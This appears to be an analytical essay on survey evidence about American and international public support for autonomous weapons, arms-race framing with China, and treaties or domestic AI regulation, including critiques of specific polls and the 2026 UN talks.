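In an experiment that Peace Research Center Prague describes, support for using autonomous weapons did not differ significantly whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. If people saw a hostile state as a special reason to accept these weapons, support should have been higher against the aggressive state. But the scenario was about fighting an enemy, and people might worry about a rival's arms programme in a way that a hypothetical battle doesn't capture.

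If allies' programmes raise support for autonomous weapons independently of rivals' programmes, public support for restraint could weaken even if no rival pulls ahead. An American government that wanted the weapons could cite its allies' programmes to justify building them. Gallup's results may already reflect some of this effect, because its question referred to "other nations" rather than adversaries. Axios mentioned China in its headline, but some respondents may have been thinking of Israel or France.

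### Does such wording lead the respondent?

On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected to Horowitz's experiment. Their dispute began with the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war under which the "dictates of public conscience" still apply where no treaty covers an issue. Human Rights Watch had used the clause to argue against autonomous weapons, and polls showing widespread opposition seemed to strengthen its case. Horowitz concluded from his results that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in violation of the clause.

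Carpenter's main complaint was that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Her own poll had asked people how they felt about the weapons and then invited them to say why. She argued that Horowitz had given respondents reasons to approve and then reported that approval went up. He would have been the first to object, she argued, if she had told people to imagine the weapons running amok and slaughtering civilians.

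She also thought the design was one-sided because it tested circumstances that favour the weapons, such as saving soldiers' lives, but none of the worries her respondents had raised, such as civilian deaths or a greater likelihood of war. In her view, even a balanced design would have missed the point about conscience, which concerns what people think is right. She compared the experiment to asking people whether they approve of torture after telling them that a bomb is about to go off and that torture works. Some will say yes, but that does not prove they have no moral objection to it.

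Carpenter argued that the objection survives such pressure, citing the 50% of respondents who still opposed autonomous weapons after reading that they were necessary and effective. This figure is hard to interpret because only 48% of the group that read no context opposed the weapons, and opposition can't have fallen from 48% to 50%. She may have taken the two figures from different questions.

Horowitz replied that he had tested whether opinions change with context, which they did, and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He left out a version in which the weapons performed worse than other weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he expected such a version to increase that opposition. Arguments in favour were a more demanding test, because if they had failed to change people's minds, that would have been especially strong evidence of firm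 opposition.

He also doubted that a neutral question reveals what people really think, because in a real debate they will hear about autonomous weapons from politicians, generals and campaigners with a case to make. Even a plain question mixes attitudes to autonomy with attitudes to weapons in general, since a pacifist will oppose an autonomous weapon because it is a weapon. Rosendorf and colleagues make the same criticism of polls that give no context.

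Carpenter replied in the comments that she objected to the inference about conscience, not to survey experiments in general. She argued that Horowitz had in effect been "asking people to turn their consciences off" for long enough to answer. On that narrower point, her argument is stronger than his. People can believe that a weapon is wrong and still want their country to have it, so a rise in support under pressure doesn't show that they never held the belief. Horowitz largely conceded this when he said that he was measuring something else.

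But Horowitz's method is better suited than hers to testing whether fear of a rival will erode support for restraint, because that prediction is about what people will back. Politicians who want autonomous weapons will mention China, and a poll that never mentions a rival can't show how people will respond to that.

Her criticism also applies less well to news of a rival than to the versions she attacked, which concerned troops and effectiveness. Telling people that an untried weapon is effective settles a disputed question for them. But it is often true that another country has a weapons programme, and voters might learn of it from a newspaper. A one-sided question about a rival still leaves out whether building the same weapons would make them safer. Respondents who read that the rival is ahead may assume that catching up is the remedy, and they aren't told that an American programme might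 push the rival to go faster or that weapons rushed into service might fail.

Such omissions can greatly affect poll results. Carpenter cited research by the political scientist Sarah Kreps on drone-strike polls, many of which were worded as if the strikes were legal and effective. When Kreps removed those assumptions, support fell, and it fell further when the questions mentioned civilian casualties. Horowitz proposed a similar test for autonomous weapons, with moral, humanitarian and military arguments on both sides. To apply the test to rivalry, researchers would tell one group about a rival's programme and give another group the same news along with the case against matching it. The difference between the groups would show how much that case reduces the rise in support.

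## Is opposition to autonomous weapons a moral line or a judgement about consequences?

When Brookings and Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries were building AI weapons, about a third of opponents dropped their opposition. They may have objected for different reasons from the rest. An opponent who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide to kill has no reason to find it less wrong when a rival has such a machine, but one who expects the weapons to do more harm than good may reconsider, because going without them then looks riskier.

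People who judge autonomous weapons by their consequences care about different consequences, so the contrast between a moral line and a judgement about consequences is too simple. News of a rival's programme does little to reassure someone who fears that the weapons will kill civilians, unless that person takes it as a sign that the technology works. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) classifies attitudes by whether people hold them as a moral conviction and whether they concern the weapon's inherent nature or its outcomes, which gives four types of reasoning. An earlier version of the paper (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) called these types "moral instinct", "moral outcome", "operational outcome" and "technology skeptics".

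If those labels mean what they appear to, each type should react differently to a rival. People of the operational-outcome type consider whether a weapon works and what their side gains from it, so a rival's programme should affect their views most. People of the moral-outcome type judge a weapon by whom it kills, so they should respond to better accuracy whether or not a rival has the weapon. Neither a rival's programme nor better accuracy should matter much to people who object by moral instinct, although some of them may think that a grave enough danger outweighs the wrong of using the weapon.

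### The reasons opponents give

In Carpenter's 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans, which she reported on Duck of Minerva, 55% opposed autonomous weapons (nearly 40% of the sample strongly), 26% favoured them and 18% were unsure. The new campaign for a ban had 53% support. Many of the unsure leaned towards caution when explaining their answers. One wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed, though a sample of 1,000 can't have included many of them.

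After sorting 500 of the written explanations, Carpenter suggested on Duck of Minerva that the opposition seemed to involve conscience. Good Authority, a political science site, lists "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians" among the four most common tags for opponents' comments, apparently from the same survey. The "civilians" tag concerns an outcome. Even comments that seem to state a principle often rest on a claim about competence. One opponent wrote that humans can think critically and that robots can't understand what they are doing. That objection might not apply to a sufficiently capable machine.

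The Ipsos polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cover far more people. Average opposition was 56% in January 2017 and 61% in December 2018. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries, found 61% again. The set of countries changed each time, so the rise between 2017 and 2018 is less certain than the stability afterward.

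Opposition to autonomous weapons changed quickly in some countries. In China, it rose from about 36% in 2017 to 60% in 2018, according to Human Rights Watch, then fell to 53% by the third poll, according to Stop Killer Robots. In Russia, it fell 10 points between the first two polls. Opposition based on a fixed moral line shouldn't shift that fast, although Ipsos' online samples in both countries over-represent richer, better-connected people and may have differed from year to year.

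Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and let them choose several. In *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose* (2019), 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% said they would be unaccountable, and 45% said they would suffer technical failures. Two years later, the shares were 66%, 53% and 42%. Since 61% of all respondents were opposed in 2019, about 40% of that year's whole sample gave the moral line as a reason (0.66 × 0.61).

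American opponents were especially likely to give a moral reason in 2018. Of the 52% who were opposed, 70% said that the weapons cross a moral line and only 19% cited technical failures. If those were their real reasons, telling Americans that the weapons make fewer mistakes should have changed few minds.

### Which drone should the commander use?

For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. In the story, a commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between two drones. A human pilot picks the target for one drone, and a computer program picks it for the other. Respondents said which drone they would prefer the commander to use.

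The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story. The paper reports the 7% in the table directly, and the other percentages were converted from its odds ratios. Odds are the share choosing the autonomous drone divided by the share choosing the other one, so 7% corresponds to odds of 7/93, or 0.075. Equal risk doubled the odds to about 0.15, which corresponds to 13%.

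| What respondents read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of the risk | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| Same risk, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | About the same as without the officers |
| The human-piloted drone carries a somewhat higher risk | About 61% |
| The human-piloted drone carries a much higher risk | About 66% |

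The main result is that a modest advantage in accuracy raised acceptance from 13% to 61%. A larger advantage added little, and the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

People given no figures seem to have assumed that the machine would make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-piloted one. By contrast, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on the US public in which the degree of machine autonomy had little effect on how far people trusted a system to be reliable. Either way, expected errors can't fully explain the preference for a human pilot, because about 87% still chose the human when both drones carried the same risk.

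That 87% is not strong evidence of principle, because respondents gave up nothing by choosing the human pilot in that version. Someone with only a faint preference for human control would choose the same drone as someone who thinks automated killing is an abomination. When the human pilot was more likely to kill civilians, most people no longer chose the pilot. They may still have had a moral objection to the machine, but protecting civilians is also a moral aim, and they had to rank the two.

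About a third of respondents refused the autonomous drone even when it was much safer. Some probably objected on principle. Others may not have believed the figures, or may have worried about something the story didn't mention, such as hacking. Because respondents had to choose one of the two drones, the results also don't show who opposed both.

Naming accountable officers made no detectable difference. This is surprising because about half of opponents in the Ipsos polls called the weapons unaccountable. In another supplementary survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose it. Zwald and colleagues also found that people blamed the operator less for civilian deaths as the machine's autonomy increased. The public seems to recognise the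 gap in responsibility but not to give it much weight when choosing a weapon.

Human dignity, the most clearly principled of the three concerns, was also the hardest to test. The researchers could not vary it in the story, because a drone's accuracy does not affect whether its autonomy offends against dignity. Instead, they surveyed 836 of the same people a month later to measure how much they cared about dignity. They asked whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated method of execution would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously.

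People who scored higher on the measure, which included the statement "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside when that drone was safer. Part of the overall link may arise because that statement nearly restates opposition to autonomous weapons. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the drones, though 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. "Dignity" may be a poor description of what bothers people. One respondent in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

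Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better than human-operated ones at telling targets from civilians, and that regulation may then be hard to sustain. The data support the first conclusion more directly than the second, because respondents were choosing a drone for one strike that would go ahead anyway. A person could prefer the more accurate drone for that strike and still want a law that keeps both sides from having it.

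### The enemy's identity and the enemy's weapons

An insurgent camp may be an easy case, because people might accept methods against terrorists that they would reject in a war between states. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this with Anja Dahlmann in *Mind over Metal*, the four-country experiment that found no significant difference between a terrorist enemy and an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague reports that information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries and that Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

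The result about the enemy is weak evidence about rivalry, because an aggressive state in such a story need not have autonomous weapons of its own. If it doesn't, a country that holds back gives up an advantage but does not fall behind. The argument about racing relies on the risk of falling behind, which arises when the rival has these weapons.

If people disliked automated killing mainly because of what it does to the victim, one would expect them to mind it less when the victim is a terrorist, but apparently they didn't. This result fits an objection to the method itself, but it fits a worry about bystanders equally well, since misidentification can kill civilians in either kind of war.

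A researcher could test the effect of rivalry by keeping the drones, the error rates and the aggressive state the same, and varying only whether that state's army already uses autonomous drones. People who object on principle should give the same answer in both versions, and so should people who care only about civilian casualties, because the error rates don't change. Any shift would come from people who worry about military disadvantage, or from people who think the rival has already broken the taboo.

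### Six military uses of AI

Respondents who read the drone stories made a choice involving lethal autonomy. In their nine-country survey, Jungherr and colleagues instead had people rate how appropriate each of six uses was, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), with 4 as the midpoint. The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries.

| Use of AI | US | UK | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
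| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that jam communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

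The last use was the least popular in all nine countries, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. The wording may have raised support, because it describes a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield and doesn't mention civilians.

In the same survey, agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control averaged 6.05 out of 7 in the US and 6.17 in Germany. Agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable averaged 5.15 in the US and 5.36 in Taiwan. Yet Americans and Taiwanese also rated a system that kills without human intervention as more appropriate than not. A consistent respondent who gave "morally unacceptable" a 6 would give "appropriate" about a 2, so the two ratings would add up to about 8. The average ratings add up to about 9.5 in the US and 10.4 in Taiwan. Many people seem to accept the principle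 as a general statement but not apply it to a concrete case.

Respondents also found the principle easier to rate. Of the 1,000 Americans, 928 rated the statement about life and death, but only 779 rated the autonomous defence system.

Jungherr and colleagues combined the six ratings into one index of support. Each extra point on a 7-point scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, after controlling for other attitudes, age, sex and education. An extra point of hawkishness was associated with 0.17 points more. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support (−0.01). For the autonomous lethal system alone, principled opposition was clearly associated with lower support, but the association with perceived benefits was still about four times as strong.

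Some people do object on principle, mainly to machines that kill on their own. Opinions about other military AI depend more on how people view AI in general. This doesn't show that people have carefully judged the military consequences. The benefits scale covers economic growth, government planning, political communication and threats to humanity, so someone who scores high on it may just like AI.

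### Why would people who fear AI want armies to use it?

Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw more risk in AI supported its military uses more. The link was small, with each extra point of perceived risk going with 0.10 points more support. This finding is compatible with the drone experiments, where risk put people off, because the risks were different. The survey asked about job losses, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, not about drones hitting the wrong target.

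The researchers suggest that some people think their own side can't do without a dangerous technology. This describes a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other will, and both end up less safe. If they are right, warnings about AI would make restraint harder by increasing demand for military AI whenever people believed a rival was racing.

The other explanations don't involve rivals. People who rate the risks of AI highly may see it as powerful and able to do both good and harm. Or they may know more about it and so be more aware of both its benefits and its dangers.

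Two of the survey's findings are mild evidence against the security dilemma. The link between perceived risk and support was fairly similar across countries, although under a security dilemma it should be stronger in places with a threatening neighbour, such as Finland and Taiwan, than in Spain. Trust in China to behave responsibly also wasn't clearly associated with support anywhere, including in the US and Taiwan. But people can distrust China without believing that it is building such weapons, and the survey didn't ask about that belief.

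The association between perceived risk and support for military AI could also reflect some people's tendency to choose high numbers whatever the statement. All four risk statements are worded in the same direction, so these people would score high on both measures. The same habit could explain why confidence in the international order, which the researchers expected to reduce support, also went with 0.10 points more support, since those statements are all worded in one direction too. Ipsos removed people who gave identical answers down whole grids of questions, which would catch the worst cases but not a milder tendency. An association of 0.10 is small enough for this to matter, and it is too weak a basis for a theory of arms races.

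### How many people would not budge?

Expected consequences don't fully explain Americans' objections to some weapons. A conjoint experiment in *Too Brutal for War* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) randomly varied the weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success in military strikes. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, but the type of weapon mattered even when the other features were the same. Respondents preferred cyber attacks most, followed by conventional strikes, then cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in that order. They often supported a strike with a more acceptable weapon over one that was more effective or killed fewer people.

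The experiment did not include autonomous weapons. In the drone study, most people gave up human control for a modest gain in accuracy, which suggests that any taboo on autonomous weapons is weaker than the one on chemical weapons. That would be unsurprising, since law and horror have reinforced the chemical taboo for a century.

Horowitz and Maxey tested their four types with two large national surveys. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different kinds of objection, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. The prevalence of moral conviction is a poor measure of how many people would keep opposing autonomous weapons, because someone with a moral conviction about civilian deaths could favour whichever weapon causes fewer of them.

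Other results give a rough idea of how many people see opposition as a moral line. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, about 36% of all American respondents opposed autonomous weapons and said they crossed a moral line. About 34% of the drone study's respondents refused the autonomous drone even when it was much safer. And 25% of the Brookings sample and 32% of Gallup's opposed building AI weapons even if other countries were doing so.

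These figures are closer together than I would expect from such different questions, and nobody knows whether they describe the same people. Most of the likely errors make them too high. Ipsos didn't ask whether anything would change respondents' minds, the drone figure includes people who doubted the numbers, and the last two include anyone who dislikes weapons in general. However, some people with a real objection will have chosen the safer drone as the lesser evil, which lowers the drone figure. A reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a third of Americans have an objection to autonomous weapons that neither better accuracy nor a rival's programme would change.

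That is too few to account for the majorities who oppose the weapons in plain polls. The other opponents' objections depend on consequences, and many of them might change sides if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, even if no rival had built any.

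## Does a rival's progress weaken support for treaties and bans?

People who come to accept autonomous weapons because other countries are building them may still want a treaty that outlaws everyone's.

A voter might most want neither side to have the weapons, accept both sides having them, and most fear that only the rival will. When the rival starts building, this voter wants to build too, but still has reason to support a treaty, because a working one would bring about the outcome they like best. A more hawkish voter, who wants only their own country to have the weapons, finds a treaty more attractive once the rival has a programme, because a monopoly is no longer possible. Distrust reduces support, however, because some people will conclude that a rival who is already building would sign the treaty and cheat.

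*AI on the Battlefield?* found that news of foreign programmes raised support for the weapons but did not affect support for global co-operation to limit them. Most people may resemble the first voter, or the news may have made hawks keener on a treaty and distrustful people less keen, so that the two reactions cancelled out.

### How small an effect could the experiment miss?

The researchers detected no effect, but they could have missed a small one. If they split the 2,500 respondents evenly among groups that read no news, news about rivals and news about allies, each group would have about 833 people. The margin of error for the difference between two groups would then be about 4.8 points for a share near one half. The researchers would detect a true fall of 3 points only about one time in four, and a fall of 7 points about four times in five.

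The experiment is therefore good evidence that support for co-operation did not collapse. It would very probably have detected a change as large as the 14-point rise in support for the weapons in Gallup's poll. It could have missed a modest decline, especially if it had more than three groups.

The two results also don't prove that the attitudes are separate, because the researchers could have missed a small change. If the news raised support for the weapons by 6 points and lowered support for co-operation by 3, they would probably detect the rise and miss the fall. It would be stronger evidence if the people whom the news made keener on the weapons stayed just as keen on co-operation.

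"Global cooperation" is also easy to favour because it has no obvious drawback. Respondents might be less enthusiastic about a specific treaty after hearing how it could help a rival.

### Convinced by the objection, and still in favour

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (PPC) tested roughly that. It surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025 and published the results in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In what PPC calls a public consultation survey, respondents read a briefing on a proposal, judge arguments for and against it, and then give a final recommendation. Experts from each side of the debate first check that the briefing is accurate and balanced and that the arguments are the strongest ones in use.

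Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the briefing from an earlier round of the survey, in 2024. The briefing explained that armies might want weapons that can fire without a human decision because thousands of them could operate at once without a matching number of human controllers, and it raised the concern that these weapons might hit civilians. Under the proposed treaty, AI could find and lock onto a target, but a human would have to decide whether to fire. Member countries would disclose how their weapons use AI and let a UN agency inspect them, and countries outside the treaty would face pressure to adopt the ban too. Respondents then said whether the US should "actively work with other nations" to create such a treaty.

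In 2025, respondents judged arguments for and against a treaty that would ban the development of the weapons and set up an international agency to enforce the ban. One opposing argument was that if the US constrained itself and its allies, enemies who used the weapons could gain the upper hand. Another was that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, compared with 74% to 81% for the supporting arguments, one of which was that the risk of the weapons getting out of control is too high. In the end, 74% favoured working for the treaty.

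Many people must have found the argument about enemies convincing and still backed the treaty. At least 60% found it convincing, and only 26% did not back the treaty. Even if that entire 26% found the argument convincing, at least another 34% of the sample (60 − 26) did too and backed the treaty anyway, which is more than half of everyone who found it convincing.

Respondents readily called arguments "convincing", though, since majorities said it of the arguments on both sides. The survey also had no comparison group that skipped the argument about enemies, so nobody knows whether that argument reduced support for the treaty. And respondents read it alongside arguments for the treaty that most of them found stronger, which a politician warning voters about China will not provide.

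An older European poll gives a rough idea of support without any of this material. Human Rights Watch's *europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) reports that 73% of respondents across ten countries wanted their country to work for an international ban, while 13% did not. Support was almost the same in Maryland's survey, but the countries and wording differ too much for the match to mean much. In Finland, which has a long border with Russia, support was only 60%, the lowest of the ten, but 28% of respondents said they did not know. That leaves at most 12% against, no more than the average. If living next to a potential enemy affected Finnish opinion in 2019, it seems to have made people unsure about a treaty more than it made them oppose one.

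### The fall from 81% to 74%

Support for the treaty in the Maryland surveys was 81% in 2024 and later fell by 7 points. If the two samples were of similar size, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, although PPC's use of opt-in panels makes that less certain.

Something specific to the weapons or to the treaty probably caused the fall. A general decline in support for regulation can't explain it, because support for several domestic rules that PPC asked about in both years changed by no more than 4 points. These rules included government tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people.

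The war in Ukraine explains the drop in support at least as well as fear of a rival does. DeepSeek released R1 between the two surveys, but most Americans hadn't heard of the company a month later. People who had seen a friendly country defend itself with drones may have become less willing to outlaw the next generation of them. The change of president may also have mattered, but if voters had simply followed a Republican administration that opposed regulation, support should have fallen most among Republicans. Republican support hardly changed (77% in 2024, 75% in 2025), while Democratic support fell from 85% to 77%. Both 2025 figures are above the overall 74%, so support must have been lower among people who identified with neither party.

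The fall is a reason not to treat support for a treaty as fixed. Even if rivalry caused all of it, the fall was small compared with the swing of about 30 points in net support for building the weapons. Net support for the treaty fell by at most 14 points, assuming that everyone who did not favour it opposed it.

### Three messages about an arms race

None of these surveys asked people to weigh co-operation with a named rival against arming. An experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) came closer. It was part of the June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans that also had them rate American and Chinese AI research, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

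Every respondent first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the US and China investing billions of dollars in AI for autonomous weapons, surveillance, cyber operations and other uses. About a quarter of the sample read nothing more. The rest read one of three messages:

- The nationalist message reported calls from military and technology leaders for the US to invest much more and stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
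- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy systems they could not fully understand or control, with a danger of rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message repeated that warning word for word but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared a catastrophe for civilisation but thought that AI could do good if people managed it properly.

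Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to co-operate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table gives the share who agreed with each, calculated from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

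| Message | Invest more in military AI | Co-operate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for military investment. Agreement was 3 percentage points lower than in the group that read no message, and disagreement was 6 points higher (20% against 14%). The Center for the Governance of AI puts the effect at 27%, which can't mean percentage points and probably refers to the average score. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), the average was about 0.62 without a message and 0.43 with the war-risk message, which is roughly 30% lower. In their summary, Zhang and Dafoe say that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description.

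Even this effect may be due to chance. Testing three messages on two statements gives six comparisons. If no message had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would look significant at the usual threshold. The common-humanity message adds to the doubt because it contained the same warning about escalation, yet its readers agreed with military investment as much as the group that read no message. Perhaps Musk's talk of world war moved people, or Hawking's more hopeful ending reassured them, but chance is just as plausible an explanation.

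If the effect is real, it mirrors the result of *AI on the Battlefield?*, because the warning about war made people less keen to arm but didn't detectably increase support for co-operation.

### Why the two statements hardly conflict

Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05, on a scale from −1 to +1), so knowing that someone wants more military AI barely helps predict whether they also want to co-operate with China. The correlation would have been strongly negative if people had seen arming and co-operating as opposites. Both statements mentioned a drawback, so respondents weren't simply approving of two pleasant ideas.

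The real relationship may be somewhat more negative than the measured correlation, because some people agree with almost any statement, which pushes the correlation up. The war-risk message also seems to have made people more aware of a conflict between the two policies, since those who read it were more likely than the others to treat them as mutually exclusive. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future messages should explain that military investment makes co-operation less likely. Their advice implies that people can hold both views partly because nobody has pointed out a tension between them.

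The Center for the Governance of AI also reports that 29% of the people who favoured co-operation favoured military investment too. But nearly half of all respondents favoured military investment, and with a correlation near zero between the two views, the share among supporters of co-operation should have been about the same. The 29% is more likely to be a share of the whole sample.

Zhang and Dafoe's experiment compared ways of talking about an AI race, so it can't show whether believing in a race changes support for co-operation. Everyone had just read that a race was beginning, including the group given no further message. Testing the effect of that belief would have required another group that rated the two statements without reading about a race. The shared introduction may also explain why the nationalist message had so little effect. Respondents had already read there that China was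 spending heavily on military AI, and the message mostly repeated this with more urgency.

The experiment does show that about half of Americans, having just read about a race with China, still wanted to work hard at co-operation, and only about one in six did not want to. In another part of the survey, 1,226 of the respondents estimated the chance that the US and China could co-operate to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Some 37% put it below 40%, and only 23% put it above 60%. Many people who favour a treaty may therefore think it worth trying for but unlikely to happen, and they might well want to build the weapons in the meantime.

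### Deterrence and disarmament at once

The much older body of research on nuclear weapons finds the same combination of views. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that nearly 60% of Americans would back a nuclear strike on Iran that killed two million people if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. In 2022, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Gibbons reported that 65% of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the UN treaty that prohibits them.

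Those figures come from separate samples, but a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023 found that the same people often hold both views. Researchers scored each respondent from 0 to 3 on support for deterrence and from 0 to 3 on support for disarmament. Respondents got one deterrence point each for approving of the US using nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on an ally, approving of it after a nuclear attack, and wanting their own country to build nuclear weapons, or more of them. They got one disarmament point each for strongly believing that using nuclear weapons can't be morally justified, wanting a smaller US arsenal, and supporting the prohibition treaty.

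In every country, a majority scored at least one point on each scale. The most common result was two points on one scale and one or two on the other. The pattern also held among veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who often read about politics, so ignorance probably isn't the main reason.

One point out of three is not much, and some of these combinations aren't contradictory. A person can approve of retaliation after a nuclear attack and still wish that nobody had the weapons. Donald Trump took a similar position in 2016, when he said the US must expand its nuclear capability until the world "comes to its senses regarding nukes". Other people may want disarmament for every country except their own. The survey could not distinguish these two groups, and neither could a question about an AI weapons treaty unless it specified what the respondent's own country would have to give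 up.

Among Americans, supporters of developing autonomous weapons and supporters of banning them must overlap in a similar way. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 53% supported developing the weapons if other nations did so first. A few months later, 74% of respondents to Maryland's survey favoured a treaty to ban their development. If both figures are roughly right for the whole country, at least 27% of Americans hold both views (53 + 74 − 100).

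When a threat becomes acute, however, a wish for disarmament may do little to stop people from arming. Support for nuclear disarmament was high in Finland and Sweden, yet after Russia's nuclear threats, political leaders in both countries persuaded their publics to join NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence. Finns and Swedes could support joining without changing their minds about disarmament. Similarly, Americans could favour a treaty on autonomous weapons for years while supporting every step their government took to build them. Whether they would accept limits that a rival had not signed, or that inspectors could not check, is a separate question.

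### Where the UN talks stand

No such treaty exists yet. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 wanted legally binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop rules within two years, but left open whether they would be binding.

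Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status are not settled. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regrets the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

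Hiebert writes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Beijing has expressed on-and-off support for some kind of ban while its army works to automate nearly every aspect of warfare. At a summit in Spain, China, the US, Russia and Israel declined to sign a declaration on the responsible use of military AI. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons remains possible under the new mandate, but any member can block it because decisions require consensus.

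## Will people accept slower AI development if China might pull ahead?

A treaty would restrain China too, but domestic rules can slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. Voters who support domestic rules may therefore be accepting a risk that China pulls ahead, whether or not they have thought about it.

Most Americans want more AI regulation when the question mentions no downside. In a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 adults, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Four months earlier, the figures were 65% and 8%. Most of the same people answered both times, so the balance of opinion seems fairly stable.

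Other pollsters have mentioned a downside of safety rules in their questions. In a few questions they mention only slower development, in some they mention lost innovation or competitiveness, and in the bluntest they warn that China might take the lead. If fear of China weakens support for safety rules, support should fall when the downside is stated more plainly.

### Slower development and lost innovation

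Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted development to go as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on technological competition with China, so it had no obvious interest in finding so much support for keeping the rules.

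The wording may still have increased support for the rules. "Maintain" suggests that the rules already exist and that someone wants to remove them, although the US had no comprehensive AI law. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so a person worried about stolen bank details could choose that answer without thinking about frontier AI. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

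The question also didn't name a rival. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted the rules, at least 59% wanted both the rules and the lead (80 + 79 − 100). Those views aren't necessarily inconsistent, because nothing in the question suggested that the US would lose its lead if development slowed.

In a 2025 survey, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had people consider objections to proposed AI rules before giving their views. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, for instance in hiring or banking, to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% found the opposing arguments convincing, including that so much caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79% favoured the tests, 78% favoured government audits of programs already in use, and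 74% favoured making companies disclose how they had trained the programs if the government asked. Requiring labels on deepfakes and banning them from campaign advertisements each had 80% support.

At least 38% of the sample must have favoured the tests despite finding an argument against them convincing (59 + 79 − 100). That is good evidence that support survives a debate about innovation, but weaker evidence about a race with China, because a bank can test its loan software without slowing the development of frontier models. The convincing objections that the university describes also concerned innovation and slow government, not a Chinese lead.

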